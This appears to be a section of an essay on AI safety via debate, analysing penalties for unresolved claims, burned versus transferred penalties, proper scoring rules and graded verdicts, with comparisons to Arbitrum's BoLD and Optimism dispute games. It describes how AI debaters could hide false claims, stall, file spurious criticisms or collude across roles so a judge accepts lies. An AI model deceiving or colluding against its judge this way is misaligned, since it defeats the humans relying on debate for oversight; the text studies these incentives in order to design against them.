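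A judge could use the same reasoning on unresolved claims instead of accepting or rejecting them all. If Alice could have settled a count by halving the list ten times but split off single entries instead, the judge can take this as a sign that she was hiding an error. This works only if the judge knows that a quicker split was available. In an argument about a drug trial or a large program, the judge often won't know, and an honest Alice may have had no better way to proceed.

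Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that never gives a wrong verdict, though it lets debaters do more than reveal facts. Alice names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them favours him, so the judge checks at most one fact. Like the single challenge to a fully written argument, this rule puts the burden of proof on the challenger. It works because Bob knows every fact and can prove the one he picks. If one of Alice's three claims were false and Bob had to guess which, Alice would win two times in three.

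## Charging debaters for claims left unresolved

A penalty lowers the reward of a debater who leaves a claim unresolved but, unlike a default, leaves the verdict to the judge. Suppose the debate reaches the depth limit while Alice's claim is still too large to check, and the judge finds it plausible. If the default is to reject unresolved claims, she loses. With a penalty of 0.5, she wins but receives 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty is meant to remove the incentive to hide a false claim without discouraging an honest debater who needs a long argument. Prover-estimator debate also adjusts rewards in every round, but it penalizes inconsistent probabilities rather than unresolved claims.

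### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and Alice is considering a claim that can't be resolved before the debate ends. The judge accepts such claims 50% of the time if they are false and 70% if they are true. If Alice leaves the claim out, her expected score is 0.1. If she makes it, she incurs the penalty whether she wins or loses.

| Penalty | Expected reward, false claim | Expected reward, true claim | Who gains by making the claim |
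|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Only the honest debater |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | Neither |

A penalty above 0.4 deters the liar, and one below 0.6 keeps the honest debater arguing. Rejecting unresolved claims by default would give Alice nothing whether she is lying or honest, so it would deter her in both cases, as a penalty of 0.7 does.

Let f and t be the judge's acceptance rates for false and true unresolved claims, and b the reward for leaving the claim out. To deter false claims without deterring true ones, the penalty has to lie between f − b and t − b. The width of this range is t − f, which measures how well the judge can tell true unresolved claims from false ones. If the judge accepts both equally often, any penalty that deters false claims also deters true ones.

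A flat penalty can still deter liars without deterring honest debaters if the honest ones finish more of their arguments. Suppose the judge accepts half of all unresolved claims, true or false, but half the time an honest Alice reduces her claim to one the judge can check, and in those debates she wins 95% of the time. She incurs the penalty in only half her debates, so she gains by making the claim as long as the penalty is below 1.25. Any penalty above 0.4 still deters a liar who never lets the debate reach a check. A flat penalty therefore needs either a judge who can sometimes tell true unresolved claims from false ones or a recursion budget that lets honest debaters finish more often than liars.

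The acceptance rates can also change during training. If Alice learns to make false unresolved claims more persuasive and the judge starts accepting 65% of them, her expected gain from each is 0.15 after a penalty of 0.5, so she again has a reason to lie. If Bob learns to attack so harshly that the judge accepts only 20% of true unresolved claims, as a weak judge might, the same penalty discourages honest debaters from making them. A trainer would have to keep measuring both rates on questions with known answers.

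A flat penalty also gives Alice no reason to prefer a true unresolved claim to a false one, because it lowers her score by the same amount for either. It only affects whether she makes such a claim at all. If every attempt the trainer compares leaves a claim unresolved, the penalty doesn't change their ranking.

### Which claims to charge for

The simplest rule penalizes Alice for every claim still unresolved when the debate ends. Under the 2020 rules, the debate continues on a single objection, so most claims stay unresolved even when nobody seriously doubts them. Bob could therefore increase Alice's penalty by refusing to concede anything. Alice could reduce it by combining several claims into one, but this would make her argument harder to check.

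Charging Alice only for challenged claims spares her a fee on claims nobody disputes, but it rewards frivolous challenges. Bob can dispute a true claim and let the rounds run out so that Alice is charged. One remedy is to charge Bob too if his challenge ends unresolved. Suppose he wins 10% of the time if he concedes. If he challenges and the claim stays unresolved, he wins 30% of the time when it is true and 50% when it is false. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a fee between 0.2 and 0.4 deters him from challenging true claims but not false ones. This range is as wide as the one for Alice's fee, and it also disappears if the judge cannot tell true unresolved claims from false ones.

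### Who receives the penalty

The trainer can add Alice's penalty to Bob's reward or remove it from the game, which economists call burning it. The table compares these choices for a penalty of 0.5, assuming the judge decides 95% of checkable claims correctly. Each cell lists Alice's expected reward first and Bob's second.

| Outcome | Alice's claim is false | Alice's claim is true |
|---|---|---|
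| The judge can check it | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Unresolved, no penalty | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Unresolved, Alice pays Bob | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Unresolved, penalty burned | 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |

If Alice's penalty goes to Bob, he gains more by leaving her false claim unresolved than by exposing it. He also gains far more than before by stalling on a true claim. Bob therefore has a reason to keep disputes open, even though the penalty is meant to encourage debaters to settle them.

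Burning the penalty restores Bob's reason to expose false claims. However, the two rewards no longer add up to 1, so the debaters can gain by cooperating. When a false claim stays unresolved, they earn 0.5 between them, whereas they would have shared 1 if Bob had conceded it. A model that plays both roles equally often could therefore double its average reward in such debates by never challenging itself, and the judge would accept its false claims.

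Irving and colleagues warn of this kind of collusion when discussing a related proposal, which would reward both debaters when both seem honest. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent. Irving and colleagues also point out that in a zero-sum game, access to past debates gives debaters no reason to play differently. A burned penalty removes that protection because the game is no longer zero-sum. Collusion would still take some coordination, because in any single debate Bob does better by challenging the false claim than by conceding it.

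### Deposits in blockchain disputes

Some blockchains already use dispute games with large financial penalties. Arbitrum One is a rollup, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. A participant posts a claim about the result with a deposit, and anyone has about seven days to dispute it, so Ethereum does not have to repeat the calculations. Since February 2025, Arbitrum has handled these disputes with a protocol called BoLD.

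*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler game that preceded its own protocol. Daria claims that a program reaches a certain state after n steps, and Charlie disputes this. They repeatedly halve the disputed range, as in doubly-efficient debate, until a single step is left. Daria has to prove that step to Ethereum, which can check it with little computation. Each player has a chess clock that runs during their turn, and a player whose clock reaches zero loses.

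The clocks limited how long a single dispute could last, but attackers could still delay the result by losing on purpose. In one attack, a member of a group posted a false claim while the others backed the true one. The others then challenged their accomplice one after another, and each lost as slowly as possible. A group of N members could delay the result by roughly 2N challenge periods at a cost of N deposits. A challenge period can be as long as a week, so a group of ten could delay the result by about twenty weeks. Because of this risk, only approved parties could take part.

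BoLD prevents this by having participants commit to the program's whole history instead of only its final state. A true claim can then be split correctly in only one way at each step, so any honest participant can take over its defence, and someone who only pretends to defend it can no longer lose the dispute for everyone. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim opposes it. According to Arbitrum's documentation, a claim wins once its timer reaches seven days, and even a dispute that begins at the last moment is settled within fourteen days of the original claim.

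Optimism, another rollup, uses its clocks to guard against last-turn moves. If a move would leave the opponent too little time to reply, the rules extend the opponent's clock to a guaranteed minimum. The game still ends, because each round narrows the dispute. An AI debate with the same guarantee could continue indefinitely unless its rules also made each reply narrow the dispute.

### Keeping confiscated money from the winner

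Posting a claim on Arbitrum One requires a deposit of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. Taking a dispute to finer levels of detail requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. The honest side gets its deposits back, and the losing side forfeits all of its deposits.

Arbitrum based the main deposit on the harm a delay could cause. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion in the network, and at 5% interest, a week's delay in withdrawing it all would have cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum estimates that the deposits also make attackers spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend. Raising this ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of about a million ether, which would keep out most honest participants as well. A debate penalty has a similar upper limit, because too large a charge silences honest debaters.

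Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says that confiscated deposits go to a community treasury, except for 1% that goes to those who put up deposits to defend the correct result. A larger reward could weaken the system, because an attacker can sometimes profit by placing the honest deposits itself.

Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, works out how such an attacker would recover its deposit. It posts a false claim, then challenges and defeats that claim from another account. If the winner receives a share α of the deposit D, the attacker loses only (1 − α)D. If α is 1, it can cause a delay and lose only fees. If 1% of a 3,600-ether deposit goes to the winner, the attacker gets back 36 ether and loses 3,564.

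An attacker may not need a second account to recover most of its deposit. Lee describes an auction in which the attacker sells challengers a guarantee that the buyer will be the first to win. Only the first winner collects the reward, so challengers bid close to its full value, and the attacker keeps the winning bid. A large reward for exposing a lie can therefore reduce the attacker's net loss from lying.

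AI debates often use copies of one model on both sides, so a penalty that transfers reward from Alice to Bob gives it to the same model in another role. This doesn't necessarily weaken the penalty if training updates each role using only that role's reward. Adding the two rewards together could weaken it, because the transfer would cancel out.

Optimism's *Incentivizing Honesty and Participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System* describes a different choice, in which every claim in a dispute carries a deposit, partly to deter frivolous claims and partly to fund rewards for challengers. Challenging a claim may take time and money, so without some reward, lies may go unchallenged. This is less of a problem in AI debate, where the trainer can assign Bob to every debate.

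The reward could also depend on speed. *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, a post on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum, suggests that rewards could shrink the longer a dispute delays the result, or disappear after a certain point. A trainer could similarly give Bob a bonus for exposing a falsehood and reduce it with each round he uses. This would give Bob less reason to stall but Alice more, since delay would reduce his bonus for catching her.

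### Why blockchain disputes can always end in a check

BoLD can confiscate a loser's whole deposit because an honest participant with enough time and money never has to leave a claim unresolved. The dispute is about a deterministic computation, so the same program and inputs always give the same result. The computation's steps are numbered, so any disputed range can be halved, and since a dispute covers at most 2⁶⁹ steps, 69 halvings are always enough to reach a single one. Participants also commit to exact states of the program, so they can't reinterpret a claim after it is challenged.

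An argument in ordinary language may have none of these properties. Alice's earlier claim that only a new drug explains a fall in hospital deaths has no numbered steps, and rebutting one alternative explanation may only lead to another. Two people who understand every word may still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough. Even when the debate reaches a small claim, a human or AI judge may get it wrong, whereas Ethereum applies fixed rules.

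A debater can get a misleading result from a computation with clear steps if those steps involve chance. In a simulation that Irving and colleagues consider, Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob could keep halving the simulation until one step remained and still find nothing clearly wrong. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

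In some cases, a proof can replace the dispute. In 2026, Arbitrum extended BoLD to accept zero-knowledge proofs, which let Ethereum verify a calculation without repeating it. A valid proof, together with confirmation from a committee, settles a claim without the usual wait. If there is no proof, the dispute game still applies. Most claims in an ordinary argument have no such proof, so honest debaters will sometimes have to leave them unresolved, and a penalty as large as BoLD's would punish them for it.

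### Scoring stated confidence

A penalty can do less harm to honest debaters if it depends on how confident they say they are. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. One such rule charges Alice (1 − q)² if her claim turns out to be true and q² if it turns out to be false, where q is the probability she stated. If she believes the true probability is p, her expected charge is

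(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. If Alice thinks her claim is 70% likely to be true, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70% and about 0.29 if she reports 99%. If she knows the claim is false, she does best by reporting 0%, which amounts to conceding.

But overstating her confidence may also help her win. In this example, saying 99% increases her penalty by only 0.084, so she gains if it raises her chance of winning by more than 8.4 percentage points. Barnes and Christiano avoided this conflict by scoring the probabilities instead of the win.

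A larger problem is that applying the rule requires knowing whether the claim is true, which an unresolved debate fails to establish. If the trainer uses the judge's verdict instead, Alice has to predict that verdict. With the acceptance rates from the start of this section, she minimizes her expected charge by stating 50% for a false claim and 70% for a true one. The expected charges are then 0.25 and 0.21, so lying raises her expected charge by only 0.04.

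The trainer could instead pay for a thorough check of a random tenth of the unresolved claims and fine Alice 5 for each one found false. If these checks are right 95% of the time, the average fine is 0.475 for a false claim and 0.025 for a true one. Alice then earns an average of 0.675 with a true claim, 0.1 by leaving the claim out and 0.025 with a false claim, so she does better to leave a claim out than to lie. This works even if the judge accepts true and false unresolved claims equally often. But somebody must be able to check the claim given enough time and money, and a model learns slowly from large, rare fines.

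### Graded verdicts

Irving and colleagues suggested scoring debaters between −1 and 1, which would make gambling less attractive to a losing debater because a heavy defeat would score lower than a narrow one. Suppose Alice will lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2, if she stays honest. A false claim would give her a 30% chance of winning with a score of 0.3 and a 70% chance of losing with −0.8. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the lie raises her expected reward from 0 to 0.3. With graded scores, it lowers her expected reward from −0.2 to −0.47.

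Graded scores still let debaters take risks that raise their score on average, such as searching for a subtle argument that may be decisive. But the judge has to supply more information, and Irving and colleagues note that it is unclear how to ask people for such scores. Averaging several votes from an AI judge is easy, but the average may measure how divided the judge is more than how bad a debater's argument was.

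Grading can even encourage debaters to bury false claims. If the judge scores every unresolved claim near zero because it cannot tell who is right, a liar who would score −0.9 after exposure gains by keeping the claim unresolved. Giving Alice −0.5 for an unresolved claim would make this less attractive, but Bob's score is always the opposite of hers, so he would receive 0.5, which would again reward him for keeping disputes open.

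### Penalties for spurious criticism

A trainer can also penalize critics for false accusations. The team that ran the four-turn Qwen debates suggested a large penalty for Bob whenever Alice can show that his criticism is spurious, but it has not reported testing the idea.

Suppose Bob wins 10% of the time if he agrees with a correct solution. If he attacks it with a false criticism, Alice exposes him a quarter of the time, and he wins 80% of the remaining debates. Counting a win as 1 and exposure as a penalty of F, his expected score from attacking is 0.6 − 0.25F, so a penalty above 2 makes attacking worse for Bob than agreeing. If the judge is weak and Alice can convince them only one time in twenty, the penalty has to exceed about 13. If that judge also mistakes one true criticism in twenty for a false one, the penalty takes an average of about two thirds of a win per debate from an honest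 Bob. Alice would also have a strong incentive to call every criticism false.

The penalty works best for accusations that are easy to check, such as those based on invented quotations. If Bob loses the debate whenever he invents a quotation, he has little to gain from inventing one, even without an additional penalty. Vague complaints that a proof is incomplete are much harder to penalize fairly, because a weak judge may not know how much detail a proof needs.

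The penalty alone would not deter Bob's back-stab in the four-turn debates, because Alice has no turn left to show that the attack is spurious. The rules would have to give her another reply limited to that attack, or have someone check it after the debate.
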